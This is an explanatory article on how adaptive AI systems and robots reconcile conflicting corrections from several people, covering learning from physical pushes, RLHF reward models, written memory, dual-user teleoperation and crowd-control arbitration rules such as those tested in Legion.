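# How an adapting AI system should handle conflicting corrections from several people

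## What happens when several people correct the same learning system?

Many machine-learning systems keep changing after release. A household robot adjusts its movements when its owner pushes its arm, and a writing assistant learns a house style from staff edits to its drafts. A *correction* is any human signal meant to change what such a system does or will do, such as a push, a command, an edit, a rating or an instruction to remember something. The person who gives it is the *corrector*, and a system that updates itself after each correction or batch of corrections while in use is an *online learner*. The standard methods for learning from corrections assume one corrector with one goal, but systems in offices, hospitals and families have several correctors, who can disagree.

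In a hypothetical office, an AI assistant drafts a weekly report and has to learn how long it should be. Ana cuts the draft to 200 words. Ben tells the assistant to remember that reports run to 250 words. Chloe gives the short version a thumbs-down and asks for 900. No single report length can satisfy all three corrections.

### What counts as a correction

Roboticists often use "correction" more narrowly. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a worker who teaches a robot arm to attach a chair leg. Guiding the arm through the whole task is a demonstration. Stepping in to fix the angle of the leg while the arm works by itself is a correction, and ranking several attempts afterwards expresses a preference. The broad sense is more useful when several people are involved, because one person's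 ranking can contradict another's physical correction.

The forms of correction differ in how much information they convey. A joystick command sets a direction for a moment. An edited draft shows the better version but not the reason for it. A thumbs-down conveys only that something was wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it among the most common ways of collecting feedback from live users. "Remember this" states a rule, but usually not its limits. For example, Ben never said whether the 250-word rule also applies to the reports that Chloe reads. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single message to a chatbot may also combine a correction, a preference and a new request, each of which calls for a different change.

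A system can also obey a correction without learning anything from it. Under impedance control, the usual way of making a robot arm safe to touch, the arm behaves like a spring, giving way when someone pushes and returning to its planned path when they let go. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, make the same point about shared control, in which the person and robot take turns leading. The person changes the motion for a while, but the robot's long-term behaviour stays the same. A chatbot can likewise revise its answer after a complaint, but as Li, Pan and colleagues note, the improvement ends with the dialogue unless something makes it persist.

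Disagreement between correctors raises two separate problems. If two operators pull one arm in different directions, the system needs an *arbitration rule*, which turns several simultaneous commands into one action, for instance by blending them. Ana, Ben and Chloe gave their corrections at different times, and their dispute covers every future report. Their assistant needs an *aggregation rule*, which turns several people's preferences into one objective or one learned behaviour. A bad arbitration ends with the motion, but a bad lesson persists and can affect people who never met the corrector.

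### Learning from one person's push

*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) shows how a robot can learn from a push while it is still doing the task. In the paper's example, a robot carries a coffee mug too high above a table, and its owner pushes the arm down because the mug would break if it fell from there. Under impedance control, the arm would rise again, and the owner would have to keep pushing until the mug arrived.

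The robot scores candidate paths on measurable qualities called *features*, such as the distance to the table, the tilt of the cup or the speed. Each feature has a weight, and the robot follows the path with the best weighted total. The designers supply the features, but only the person knows the right weights. A push is therefore evidence that the robot's current weights are wrong.

When the push comes, the robot first works out what path the person seems to want. It takes its planned path and bends it smoothly in the direction of the force, so that a shove at one instant lowers the stretch around it as well. It then compares the bent path with the planned one and updates its weights:

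$$\hat\theta^{\,t+1} = \hat\theta^{\,t} + \alpha\left[\Phi(\xi_H^t) - \Phi(\xi_R^t)\right]$$

Here $\hat\theta^{\,t}$ is the robot's estimate, at time $t$, of $\theta$, the true weights the person has in mind. $\xi_R^t$ is the path the robot had planned, and $\xi_H^t$ is the bent path attributed to the human. The function $\Phi$ adds up each feature along a path, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets how far one push moves the weights. Suppose closeness to the table adds up to 3 along the planned path and 5 along the bent one, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The weight on closeness then rises by 0.2. If the cup tilts equally on both paths, the weight on tilt does not change. The robot then plans the rest of the journey with the new weights.

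Bajcsy and colleagues derive the rule by assuming that the person is roughly rational, meaning that the better a path is by the true weights, the more likely the person is to push toward it, with a penalty for effort. Combining this assumption with a starting guess at the weights and solving approximately for the most probable weights gives the update. After a series of pushes, the robot's estimate is the starting guess plus $\alpha$ times the sum of all the feature differences so far. The sum runs over moments in time and has no index for who pushed, so it treats every push as coming from the same person. If Ana pushes the arm down and Ben pushes it up, the two terms work against each other exactly as if one person had changed their mind.

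The method worked well in the case it was designed for. Ten participants corrected a seven-jointed arm on three tasks: keeping a cup upright, keeping it near the table, and steering it clear of a laptop. Compared with impedance control, learning reduced the force participants exerted and the time they spent pushing, and brought the motion closer to the target. Their average rating of whether the robot understood what they wanted rose from 1.7 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale, though they found the learning robot no more predictable. The sample was narrow, since all ten came from the Berkeley community and had technical backgrounds. Bajcsy and colleagues expected that participants might want different things, so they chose the desired path themselves and showed it to everyone beforehand. This was a sensible way to measure performance, but it means the experiment did not test disagreement about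 the goal.

Later work relaxes other assumptions but keeps this one. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) grants that different users have different objectives, which may even shift from day to day, but its model holds a single $\theta$ constant through the task. Li, Canberk and colleagues drop the assumption that each push is an independent event. In their example, two robot arms carry a bag of groceries, and a person can handle only one arm at a time. When the person moves that arm away from an obstacle, the bag gets squeezed. A robot that interprets this push in isolation learns that the person likes squeezed bags. Their method interprets the whole sequence of pushes together, as steps toward one aim. That helps with one person, but if the pushes came from two people with opposed aims, the method would still fit a single set of weights to all of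 them.

### Learning from comparisons

Pushes, ratings and off-switches look like unrelated kinds of data. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one model covers them. Every correction, on their account, is a choice from a set of options, and each option corresponds to some behaviour of the robot. Someone who hits the off-switch could have left it alone. Switching off corresponds to the path in which the robot freezes at that moment, leaving it alone corresponds to the path it was about to take, and the choice is evidence that the first is better. The probability that a person picks option $c$ is

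$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)$$

where $\psi(c)$ is the behaviour that the option stands for, $r$ is the *reward*, a score for how good that behaviour is, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random. Again there is one $r$, the "intended reward". The recent *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still models demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and the off-switch with one set of reward weights.

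Language models learn mostly from the two-option case. A person sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, gives each reply a score and sets the probability that a judge prefers reply $i$ to reply $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

The chance that a reply is chosen depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply about a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%.

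*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) builds on this formula. In Lambert's description, developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and use them to train a *reward model*, usually a language model altered to output a single score. Training adjusts the reward model to score the replies people chose above the ones they rejected. It does this by minimising $-\log\sigma(r_c - r_r)$ over all the pairs, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and the rejected reply and $\sigma$ is the function on the right of the Bradley-Terry formula. Finally, the language model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely.

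Hundreds of people may supply the comparisons, but the reward model's only inputs are a prompt and a reply, with nothing to identify the rater. If Ana is certain the short report is better and Chloe is certain the long one is, their choices pull the two scores together, just as if one person were unsure which to prefer. Training can also discard how strongly people prefer a reply. Lambert describes an early Anthropic interface that recorded eight grades of preference between two replies, but training used only which reply won. He also notes that reinforcement learning developed around clearly defined goals, and that reducing many people's desires to a single function fits poorly with that origin.

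Corrections to robots can be handled the same way. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turned 876 corrections from 120 people into pairs, with the corrected motion preferred to the motion it replaced. They trained scoring functions on these pairs, and the functions also worked for participants outside the training data. Because the method scores each motion relative to a candidate goal, it allows for people who share a standard for good motion but send the robot to different places. Pooling corrections does less harm when people differ only in something the model represents, such as the goal.

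### Weights or written memory

Once the assistant has worked out a lesson, it can store it in the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts (in the robot's case, a handful of feature weights). It can also store the lesson in a written memory, a set of notes outside the model. The system searches these notes and copies the ones that seem relevant into its prompt. *Memento-Skills* (2026) notes that continual retraining is costly and complex, so most language-model agents run with frozen weights and can adapt only through the prompt or the memory.

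Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built a memory of this kind for a writing assistant. When a user edits a draft heavily, the method prompts the language model to describe a preference that would explain the edit. It stores the description with a numerical summary of the document. For the next document, it finds the most similar earlier ones, uses the model to merge their descriptions into one, and adds the result to the prompt. Over 200 rounds of summarising articles and writing emails, the method's drafts needed less editing than those from the alternatives the researchers tried. However, the "user" was GPT-4 simulating preset preferences. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) also criticises the benchmark, reporting only a weak link between how well a method inferred the preferences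 and how well it then wrote. Still, written memory can produce lasting gains elsewhere. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights that stored outcome verdicts and after-the-fact corrections solved 2.6 times as many tasks at the first attempt as the same model with a fixed reference library.

The method of Gao and colleagues also assumes a single corrector, since its prompt describes what "this user" prefers. It retrieves notes by document similarity, regardless of who made the edit. In the office example, it would retrieve both Ana's and Chloe's notes about weekly reports and merge them.

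That is easier to repair in a memory than in weights. A note can record its *provenance* (who gave the correction, when, and in what context) and its *scope* (the people, tasks and period to which it applies). According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), once an experience has spread across a model's weights, its scope is hard to pin down, and tracing or deleting it is much harder than in an external store. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes the same trade-off: weights are fast to consult but hard to audit, while an external memory takes more resources per query but can be inspected and, in principle, reversed. Being able to reverse a correction matters a good deal if Chloe's 900 turns out to be a typing error.

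Keeping separate notes does not settle the dispute, however. As a store grows, it fills up with stale and conflicting entries, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* counts among the causes of bad retrieval. Training can also limit where some corrections apply. Li, Pan and colleagues split each message into requirements that every valid answer must meet, refinements that suit only some situations, and material with no usable lesson. The requirements train one small set of added weights that shapes the default behaviour, and the refinements train another that is used when they apply. However, they sort the pieces by how they relate to the task, without considering whose requirement each one was.

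### Four reasons for one number

Chloe's 900 might come from any of four causes, and the assistant sees the same number each time.

She may have made an error. Perhaps she meant 300 or was thinking of the annual review. Such errors are constant when people correct robots, because a person who pushes a robot's arm toward the table may tip the cup by accident. Losey and colleagues assume that each push is meant to correct one feature, so their robot finds the feature that best explains the push and updates only that feature's weight. More generally, a system can ask again or wait for more corrections, since accidental errors tend to cancel out.

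She may know something that Ana and Ben do not, for instance that the client's auditors reject any report without a full account of methods. In that case, the system should find out her reason and tell Ana and Ben, who might change their minds immediately. A vote would be a mistake here because it would let two uninformed people overrule the informed one.

All three may also know the same facts but want different things. More data will not resolve this, and an assistant that treats the differences between their corrections as noise will wait for an agreement that never comes. It can write a separate report for each reader where the work allows it. Where everyone must share one report, someone has to choose a rule for combining their corrections, and that choice requires a judgement about fairness that cannot be derived from the corrections themselves.

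The last possibility is bad intent. Chloe may want the assistant to look so long-winded that the office gets rid of it. In a milder case, she would be happy with 600 but asks for 900 because she expects to be bargained down. Waiting for more corrections helps when someone has made a slip, but here it gives Chloe more chances to change the result, so the assistant has to limit how far any one person can move it. None of the learning methods above can represent such a person. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, the reliability $\beta$ can be zero or positive, so the worst corrector the model can represent is a random one. Someone who deliberately picks the worse option would need a negative $\beta$. The model therefore treats hostile feedback as sincere feedback from a person with odd tastes.

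The assistant therefore has three tasks. *Resolving* means settling on a length for the next report, and a default for later ones, when 200, 250 and 900 cannot all be right. *Attributing* means recording who gave each number and how far it applies, so that the assistant can honour Ana's 200 in reports for Ana without imposing it on Chloe. *Resisting* means keeping anyone from manipulating the result for their own ends, while still treating all three as *principals*, the people whose goals or instructions the system is meant to serve. Resisting depends on attributing, because if the assistant trained Chloe's 900 into its weights in March without recording where it came from, it could not cleanly undo the effect on learning in June that she was exaggerating.

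## How do two people share control of one robot arm?

When two people steer one machine at the same time, it has to respond immediately, and any disagreement between them shows in how it moves. Engineers have studied this since at least the mid-2000s as *dual-user teleoperation*. Two operators each hold a motorised hand controller, and both controllers steer a single remote robot arm, such as one carrying a surgical instrument. The motors also push back on the operators' hands, so each person can feel some of what the arm touches and what the other person is doing. Engineers call this feedback through touch and force *haptic*.

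Surgical training motivated much of this work. A trainee and an experienced surgeon operate together, and the surgeon gradually hands over control. *Nonlinear Trilateral Teleoperation Stability Analysis subjected to Time-varying Delays* (Hashemzadeh, Sharifi and Tavakoli, 2016) also describes a use in rehabilitation for patients with one impaired arm. The patient moves one controller with the healthy arm, the robot moves the impaired arm in mirror image, and a therapist corrects the movement with the other controller. In both settings, the two people usually agree on the goal but differ in skill, and the methods were designed for that situation.

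### Blending two commands

The usual arbitration rule is a weighted average of the two hand positions:

$$x_{\text{arm}} = \alpha x_1 + (1-\alpha)\, x_2$$

Here $x_{\text{arm}}$ is the position the arm should take, $x_1$ is the position of the trainee's hand and $x_2$ is the position of the trainer's hand. The *dominance factor* $\alpha$ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much of the arm's motion each person controls. It is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in the learning rule for pushes, which set the size of an update. If the trainee's hand is at 10 cm, the trainer's is at 6 cm and $\alpha$ is 0.25, the arm goes to 7 cm.

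Hashemzadeh and colleagues use the same kind of average to produce the forces. Each hand controller's motors pull the operator's hand toward its own target position. The trainee's target is $\alpha x_{\text{arm}} + (1-\alpha)x_2$, a blend of the positions of the arm and the trainer's hand. The trainer's target is $\alpha x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_{\text{arm}}$.

At $\alpha = 0$, the trainer alone moves the arm. The trainee's target is the trainer's hand, so the trainee feels a strong pull along the trainer's movements but nothing directly from the tissue. At $\alpha = 1$, the trainee alone moves the arm and feels what it touches. The trainer's controller follows the trainee's hand, so the trainer can judge the trainee's skill by feel. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the arm moves toward the midpoint between the two hands, and each person feels a pull toward a point halfway between the arm and the other person's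 hand. Training can start with $\alpha$ near 0 and move toward 1 as the trainee improves.

The pulls disappear only when both hands and the arm are in the same position, so when the two people disagree about where to go, at least one of them feels a pull on their hand.

### Who sets the dominance factor?

The simplest policy is to fix the shares by expertise. *A Multilateral Impedance-Controlled System* (Cheng and Tavakoli, 2019), a design for operating on a beating heart, extends this rule to one trainer and any number of trainees. The arm follows $\alpha_1x_1 + \alpha_2x_2 + \dots + \alpha_nx_n$, where the weights add up to 1 and each trainee's weight represents their skill. At first the trainer has all the weight. The trainees' controllers guide them along the trainer's path, and their mistakes cannot reach the heart. They get a share of the control only after a skills assessment. Cheng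 and Tavakoli did not study how to assess skill, and they assigned the weights at random in their experiments. The results therefore show that the system can run with unequal shares, but not what the shares should be.

Fixed shares also don't help when a competent trainee suddenly slips. *A Dual-user Teleoperation System with Online Authority Adjustment for Haptic Training* (Liu, Lelevé and colleagues, 2015) describes a system whose dominance factor can be adjusted during the session, either by hand or automatically. *Robust Impedance Control for Dual User Haptic Training System* (Heidari, Motaharifar and Taghirad, 2019) describes a simple manual version, in which the trainee operates until the trainer presses a pedal to take authority. The pedal makes it clear who is in charge, but the trainer has to notice the problem in time.

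Automatic schemes try to detect the problem from the movements themselves. In *A force reflection robust control scheme with online authority adjustment*, Motaharifar and Taghirad (2020) measure the distance between the trainer's position and the trainee's and average it over a *sliding window* of the most recent readings, dropping the oldest as each new one arrives. Suppose the last five distances are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 cm, which average 2 cm. If the trainee then slips by 8 cm, the window becomes 1, 2, 3, 3 and 8, and the average rises to 3.4 cm. The trainee loses some authority but not all of it, and regains it once the slip leaves the window. A longer window makes control steadier but slower to react to real trouble.

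Other designs differ in what they measure or adjust. In *A Dual-User Teleoperation System with Adaptive Authority Adjustment for Haptic Training*, Liu's group evaluates the trainee's behaviour against an adaptive virtual boundary and adds an overruling function for special cases. In *Robust Control of Collaborative Dual-User Haptic Training System*, Rashvand, Motaharifar and colleagues (2025) keep the settings of the trainer's device constant and vary how the trainee's device responds to force, based on the trainee's performance relative to the trainer's.

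Motaharifar and Taghirad's scheme measures error against the position of the trainer's hand, which it treats as correct. That is reasonable in a training session. But if two experienced surgeons prefer different approaches to the same organ, the scheme counts their disagreement as a lack of skill in whichever surgeon is using the trainee's controller, and reduces that surgeon's authority.

It is also unclear which of these schemes works best for their users. The experiments mostly test whether the control method performs as designed. *Towards a Dual-User Haptic Training System User Feedback Setup* reports preliminary work on an evaluation with end users, but its first results mainly revealed technical and organisational problems. Comparing the architectures remained a future goal.

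### Why one factor may not be enough

A single $\alpha$ sets both who moves the arm and what each person feels, so a trainer cannot feel only the tissue while the trainee operates. The trainee's hand, $x_1$, drops out of the trainer's target, $\alpha x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_{\text{arm}}$, only when $\alpha = 0$, and the trainee then has no control of the arm.

In *Adaptive Control of Dual User Teleoperation with Time Delay and Dynamic Uncertainty*, Motaharifar, Bataleblu and Taghirad use three independent factors, one for the arm and one for each hand controller. The arm can then follow the trainee completely while both controllers follow the arm, so both people feel the tissue. Cheng and Tavakoli achieve a similar result by sending the contact force at the instrument to every operator, regardless of that person's share of control. They first remove the rapid oscillation caused by the heartbeat.

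### Changing authority in the middle of a task

Changing the dominance factor during an operation can make the system unstable. The hands, the motors and the arm push on one another in a loop, often with a communication delay. If the loop is badly designed, a small disturbance can turn into a growing oscillation, which is dangerous when the arm is holding a scalpel.

To rule it out, Hashemzadeh and colleagues define a quantity that behaves like the system's total energy and prove that it never increases. Their proof assumes that the people and the tissue are *passive*, which roughly means that they can put only a limited amount of net energy into the system. Part of the quantity is a spring-like term, $\tfrac{1}{2}k(e_1^2 + e_2^2)$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the distances of the two hands from their targets and $k$ is a stiffness. The targets depend on $\alpha$, which the proof treats as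 a constant.

Changing $\alpha$ can increase the stored energy even if the hands and the arm stay still. Suppose the trainee's hand is 20 cm to the left of centre, the trainer's is 20 cm to the right, and the arm is in the middle. At $\alpha = 0.5$, each hand is 30 cm from its target, and the spring term is $\tfrac{1}{2}k(900 + 900) = 900k$. If $\alpha$ then switches to 1, the trainee's hand is 20 cm from its new target and the trainer's is 40 cm away, so the term becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}k(400 + 1600) = 1000k$. The stored energy has risen by 11%, and the arm's own target has jumped 20 cm to the left. A series of badly timed switches could keep adding energy.

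Motaharifar, Sharifi and colleagues (2023), in *A dual robust control architecture with variable stiffness and damping parameters*, point out that most designs for joint training do not address the switching of dominance and the stability of the whole system together. In their design, the trainee normally works with minimal interference, and the expert can step in when necessary. The system transfers authority by adjusting in real time how strongly each controller tracks its target, and they prove that the combined system stays stable during the transfer. Liu's group guards against instability by writing the adaptive system's equations in a form that accounts for the energy in every part.

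### Two safe routes with an obstacle between them

Leave the two hands where they were, 20 cm to either side, and place an obstacle in the middle. Both operators have seen it. The trainee is steering around it on the left and the trainer on the right, and either route would be safe. Equal blending gives

$$0.5 \times (-20) + 0.5 \times 20 = 0$$

and the arm drives straight into the obstacle.

Slightly unequal weights do not help much. The blended position is $20 - 40\alpha$ centimetres from the centre. If the arm must stay at least 10 cm from the centre to get past, every $\alpha$ between 0.25 and 0.75 causes a collision. The arm gets past only if one person has at least three quarters of the control, so sharing control more evenly makes the result worse. A proof of stability does not rule out a collision, because an arm can be stable while resting against an obstacle it has hit.

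Averaging is popular because it works well when two people follow the same path and each wobbles a little, since their errors partly cancel. *Haptic Human-Robot Collaboration* (Groten, 2011), a doctoral thesis on how pairs of people move things together, cites a tracking experiment by Khademian and Hashtrudi-Zaad in which six trainees performed better with a dominance factor between 0.25 and 0.75 than at the extremes. In the obstacle example, that same range leads to a crash. A system that blends commands therefore needs some way to tell whether two people are wobbling around one route or choosing different routes, and a weighted average doesn't provide one.

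When there is a choice between routes, the trainer's pedal settles it by replacing the blend with one person's command. *A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination* (2026) uses *leases* for teams of robots, which give an operator authority over a particular robot for a time and let them hand it over to a colleague. Larger groups can vote or elect a leader, but two people who disagree have no majority. *Joint Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation* (2025) collected each participant's choice and confidence level in 100 driving trials. Confidence could break a tie between two operators if neither overstates it.

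Another option is to give each person control of a different part of the machine, so that their commands cannot conflict. De Baar, van der Helm and Abbink describe the standard industrial way to handle heavy loads remotely, in which one operator runs a crane that carries the weight and another runs a robot that positions the load sideways. The two operators can still get in each other's way, probably in part because neither is aware enough of what the other is doing. De Baar and colleagues propose linking the operators' controllers through the shared task, so that each can feel the other's actions.

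### Does it help to feel the other person?

In the obstacle example, the force feedback at least gives a warning. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the trainee's target is 10 cm to the right of the obstacle and the trainer's is 10 cm to the left. Each feels a strong pull toward the other's side before the arm hits anything.

In *Shared-Control Paradigms in Multi-Operator-Single-Robot Teleoperation*, Feth, Tran and colleagues (2009) tested whether this kind of contact is useful. Participants used a remote robot for a pointing task, either alone, in pairs who could only see the joint result, or in pairs who could also feel each other. Accuracy was the same in all three conditions. The pairs who could feel each other finished fastest, and the pairs who could only see the result were no faster than a single operator.

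Groten describes experiments by Reed and Peshkin in which pairs turned a device to a target faster than individuals did, even though the researchers had doubled the device's inertia for pairs to keep the workload per person equal. Most participants still felt that their partner was interfering.

In pointing tasks, both people want to reach the same target. Groten's experiments introduced conflicting aims. Two participants sat on opposite sides of a wall, each with a handle that slid along a line. Together they moved one virtual object along a path that scrolled down their screens. In one condition they felt the object and each other, and in the other they felt only the object.

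When both screens showed the same path, partners worked harder if they could feel each other and did not track the path significantly more accurately, although they divided the effort more evenly. A second experiment, with 29 pairs, added forks in the path. One branch was thicker and so easier to follow, and the thicker branch could differ between the two screens. As the partners' preferences moved further apart, performance fell when they could not feel each other but held up when they could, although they had to work harder. This is fairly good evidence that people can negotiate a route through touch alone.

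Communicating through a shared object does not always work. At some forks, one participant's screen showed both branches and the other's showed only one. The pair should always have taken the single branch, because it was the only route both could follow, but they took it in only about 70% of cases. The participants knew that their pay depended on joint performance, so unwillingness to cooperate is an unlikely explanation. Groten suggests that it may be hard to communicate with a partner who controls the object most of the time. When she included these forks in the analysis, feeling the partner no longer improved performance.

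### How partners settle who leads

Groten also measured dominance directly, as each person's share of the force that moved the object. In the single-path experiment, 24 people each worked with three partners. Averaged over a trial, each partner nearly always supplied between 40% and 60% of the force, but the split was seldom exactly even. The lead could switch rapidly between partners within a trial. Groten found no link between how unequal a pair was and how accurately it tracked the path, but compared only 12 pairs.

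How much control a person took depended largely on their own habits. When partners could feel each other, about 64% of the variation in dominance came from tendencies that people carried from one partner to the next, and about 25% came from the particular pairing. Groten concludes that a robot partner can keep a fairly constant level of dominance and needs to adapt only to a limited extent to each new person.

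The person who pushed more before a fork was also more likely to choose the branch. Groten's statistical model used the type of fork, whether the partners could feel each other, and each person's share of the force three to five seconds before the decision. It correctly predicted who would prevail in 71–72% of cases when the partners could feel each other and in about 65% when they could not, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this accuracy came from the type of fork, so force alone is a weaker guide than these figures suggest.

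She therefore recommends that a robot partner reduce its share of the force when it detects that a decision is coming but has no information about which option is better. This signals to the person that the choice is theirs. The 64% figure is a reason not to go further and let whoever pushes harder choose the route, since a hard push may reflect a person's usual way of handling things more than any knowledge of the route.

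### Who pushed?

In *co-manipulation*, people hold the same object, or the robot itself. Their forces add up physically, so no software needs to blend their commands, but the total isn't enough to work out how hard each person pushed. Suppose Ana pushes a robot's arm down with 20 newtons while Ben pushes it up with 15. A force sensor at the robot's wrist registers 5 newtons downward, the same as if one person had pushed down with 5. If Ben also pushes with 20, the sensor reads zero, as it would if nobody were pushing.

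Groten could calculate each person's share because every participant had their own handle. In teleoperation systems, each operator also has their own controller. Cheng and Tavakoli fit a force sensor to every hand controller, and Rashvand and colleagues estimate the interaction forces by calculation. These systems can therefore tell who gave each command with little extra work. A household robot that two people grab by the forearm has no separate handles, so its designers would have to add something, such as touch-sensitive skin or cameras, to tell the two people apart.

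Attribution matters even more if the robot will learn from the push. Studies of robots that learn from two people's physical corrections appear to be rare. The methods of Losey and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Mehta and Losey all assume a single teacher. Dual-user systems handle two people at once and can adjust how much each one controls, but they do not learn what either person wants. The obvious experiment would be to give two people different goals, let both push the same arm, and then observe how it behaves after they leave.

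The single-teacher methods suggest that a robot learning from the total force on its arm would not detect a disagreement between two people. Suppose the robot is carrying a mug too high above the table, and Ana pushes its arm down with 20 newtons while Ben pushes up with 15. It would learn a mild preference for a slightly lower path, which neither of them was trying to teach it. If they pushed equally hard, it would learn nothing and carry on as if its path suited everyone. With a separate force reading for each person, it could detect the disagreement and ask them about it before changing any weights.

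## What works when a crowd steers one machine?

Engineers first explored letting a crowd operate one machine with robots on the internet. In 1994, the roboticist Ken Goldberg and colleagues put an industrial arm online and let visitors to a website take turns using its air jet to uncover objects buried in sand. Goldberg's group later let many people steer one arm at once by averaging their inputs. In *Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation*, Nguyen, Fleming and colleagues (2025) credit that later system with showing that groups could outperform individuals in noisy conditions.

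Averaging people's inputs can steer a robot into an obstacle that everyone meant to avoid. *Networked Telerobots* (Song, Goldberg and Chong, 2008) recommends averaging when the inputs are directions of movement, and voting when people are choosing between distinct options.

Goldberg's next system, the Tele-Actor, therefore used votes on a shared image. The Tele-Actor was a person with a camera who took orders from an online audience. Audience members saw a photograph and a question, such as which test agent to add next, and each answered by placing a coloured marker on the photograph. They could see one another's markers and move their own until time ran out. The server then sent the most popular region to the Tele-Actor. *Collaborative Tele-directing*, by Donath, Spiegel and colleagues, describes a related design in which participants also wrote the options, by typing goals such as "go down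 the stairs" onto a paused video. Posting and voting used up points, and anyone who had posted or backed the winning goal earned a bonus.

These systems decided one step at a time, but steering a moving robot requires continuous decisions, often with no time to pause for a vote.

### Five rules for one set of controls

The most informative comparison is in *Real-time Crowd Control of Existing Interfaces* (2011), in which Lasecki, Murray and colleagues tested five arbitration rules. Their system, Legion, lets a computer user draw a box around part of the screen, describe a task and hand it over to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The workers watch live video of the boxed area and press keys or click. Legion turns their inputs into a single stream of commands, as if from one user.

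Under the *solo* rule, one worker has control throughout. *Mob* passes on every input from every worker as it arrives. *Vote* divides time into one-second periods called *epochs*, takes each worker's latest input and carries out the action with the most weighted support. *Active* puts a random worker in charge and replaces them after five epochs without input. *Leader* gives control to whoever has the highest weight at the start of each epoch.

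The weights measure agreement with the crowd. Under the leader rule, Legion updates them after each epoch:

$$w_i^{(t+1)} = \lambda\, w_i^{(t)} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{a_i \cdot c}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

Here $w_i^{(t)}$ is the weight of worker $i$ in epoch $t$. The list $a_i$ gives the share of that worker's inputs that went to each action, and $c$ gives the same shares for the whole crowd. The fraction is the *cosine similarity* of $a_i$ and $c$, which is 1 if the proportions match and 0 if the lists have no action in common. The number $\lambda < 1$ sets how much past agreement counts.

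Suppose three quarters of the crowd's inputs are "forward" and one quarter are "left". A worker who pressed only "forward" has a similarity of 0.95, and one who pressed only "left" has 0.32. If both began with a weight of 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 0.9, their new weights are 0.54 and 0.48. The vote rule replaces the fraction with the combined weight of everyone who chose the same action as the worker, divided by the number of voters.

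Neither formula measures whether an action was right. If only one worker has noticed an obstacle, steering around it lowers that worker's weight until the others notice it too.

### Driving a robot into a kettle

In the first experiment, workers had to drive a cheap webcam on wheels into a tea kettle a few feet away. Objects blocked the direct path, and the robot veered left when told to go straight. Lasecki and colleagues ran ten trials with each rule and stopped any that lasted more than ten minutes. On average, about three workers voted in each epoch.

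| Rule | Who controls the robot | Successful trials | Average completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | One worker throughout | 4 of 10 | 56 s |
| Mob | Everyone at once | 8 of 10 | 206 s |
| Vote | The most-supported action each second | 8 of 10 | 232 s |
| Active | A random worker, until they go quiet | 10 of 10 | 166 s |
| Leader | The worker who agrees most with the crowd | 10 of 10 | 102 s |

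The solo rule was the fastest when it worked, and not much slower than the 46 seconds that local students needed. But workers who did not finish quickly tended to disconnect, and nobody replaced them. The active rule solved that problem. The leader rule was significantly faster than the active rule, which suggests that it helps to choose the person in charge by agreement, beyond the benefit of having one person in charge. Voting was no better than letting everyone's commands through.

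With only ten trials per rule, the difference between 8 and 10 successes means little. If two failures were distributed at random among the twenty vote and leader trials, both would occur under the same rule nearly half the time. A second task produced much stronger evidence against voting.

### Why voting failed at a spreadsheet

Workers had to copy a handwritten table from a photograph into an online spreadsheet, with every label and number correct. Voting succeeded in none of its ten trials, while active and leader each succeeded in nine. Active and leader took an average of 100 and 78 seconds respectively, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lasecki and colleagues did not test solo or mob on this task.

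The robot course was designed to have only one general route, but people can fill in a table in any order. Suppose two workers are going row by row, two are going column by column, and a fifth keeps hesitating. One second, the row plan has more votes, and the cursor moves right. The next, the column plan has more votes, and the crowd enters a number that belongs one cell down. The result fits nobody's plan, even though each keystroke had the most support when it was chosen.

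The same can happen with two routes around an obstacle. Voting never averages opposing plans, but as workers pause, join or leave, the lead can switch between left and right over several seconds until the robot hits the obstacle.

Delay and crude measurement add to the problem. In a separate test, workers took an average of 0.85 seconds, including network delay, to type a letter that appeared on the screen. With one-second epochs, two people responding to the same event could easily vote in different epochs. Legion also grouped clicks using a fixed grid over the screen, so two clicks on the same button could count as different actions. Better timing and a smarter grid would reduce these errors, but people would still have different plans.

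A leader's actions at least belong to one plan, but the leader's mistakes go straight to the machine. Lasecki and colleagues accept that a slower rule may be better where errors have serious consequences. They also suggest combining rules, with the mob driving most of the time and a leader taking over at decision points. They propose grouping workers by strategy, so that when a leader drops out, the replacement is likely to continue the same plan.

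### Paying people to agree

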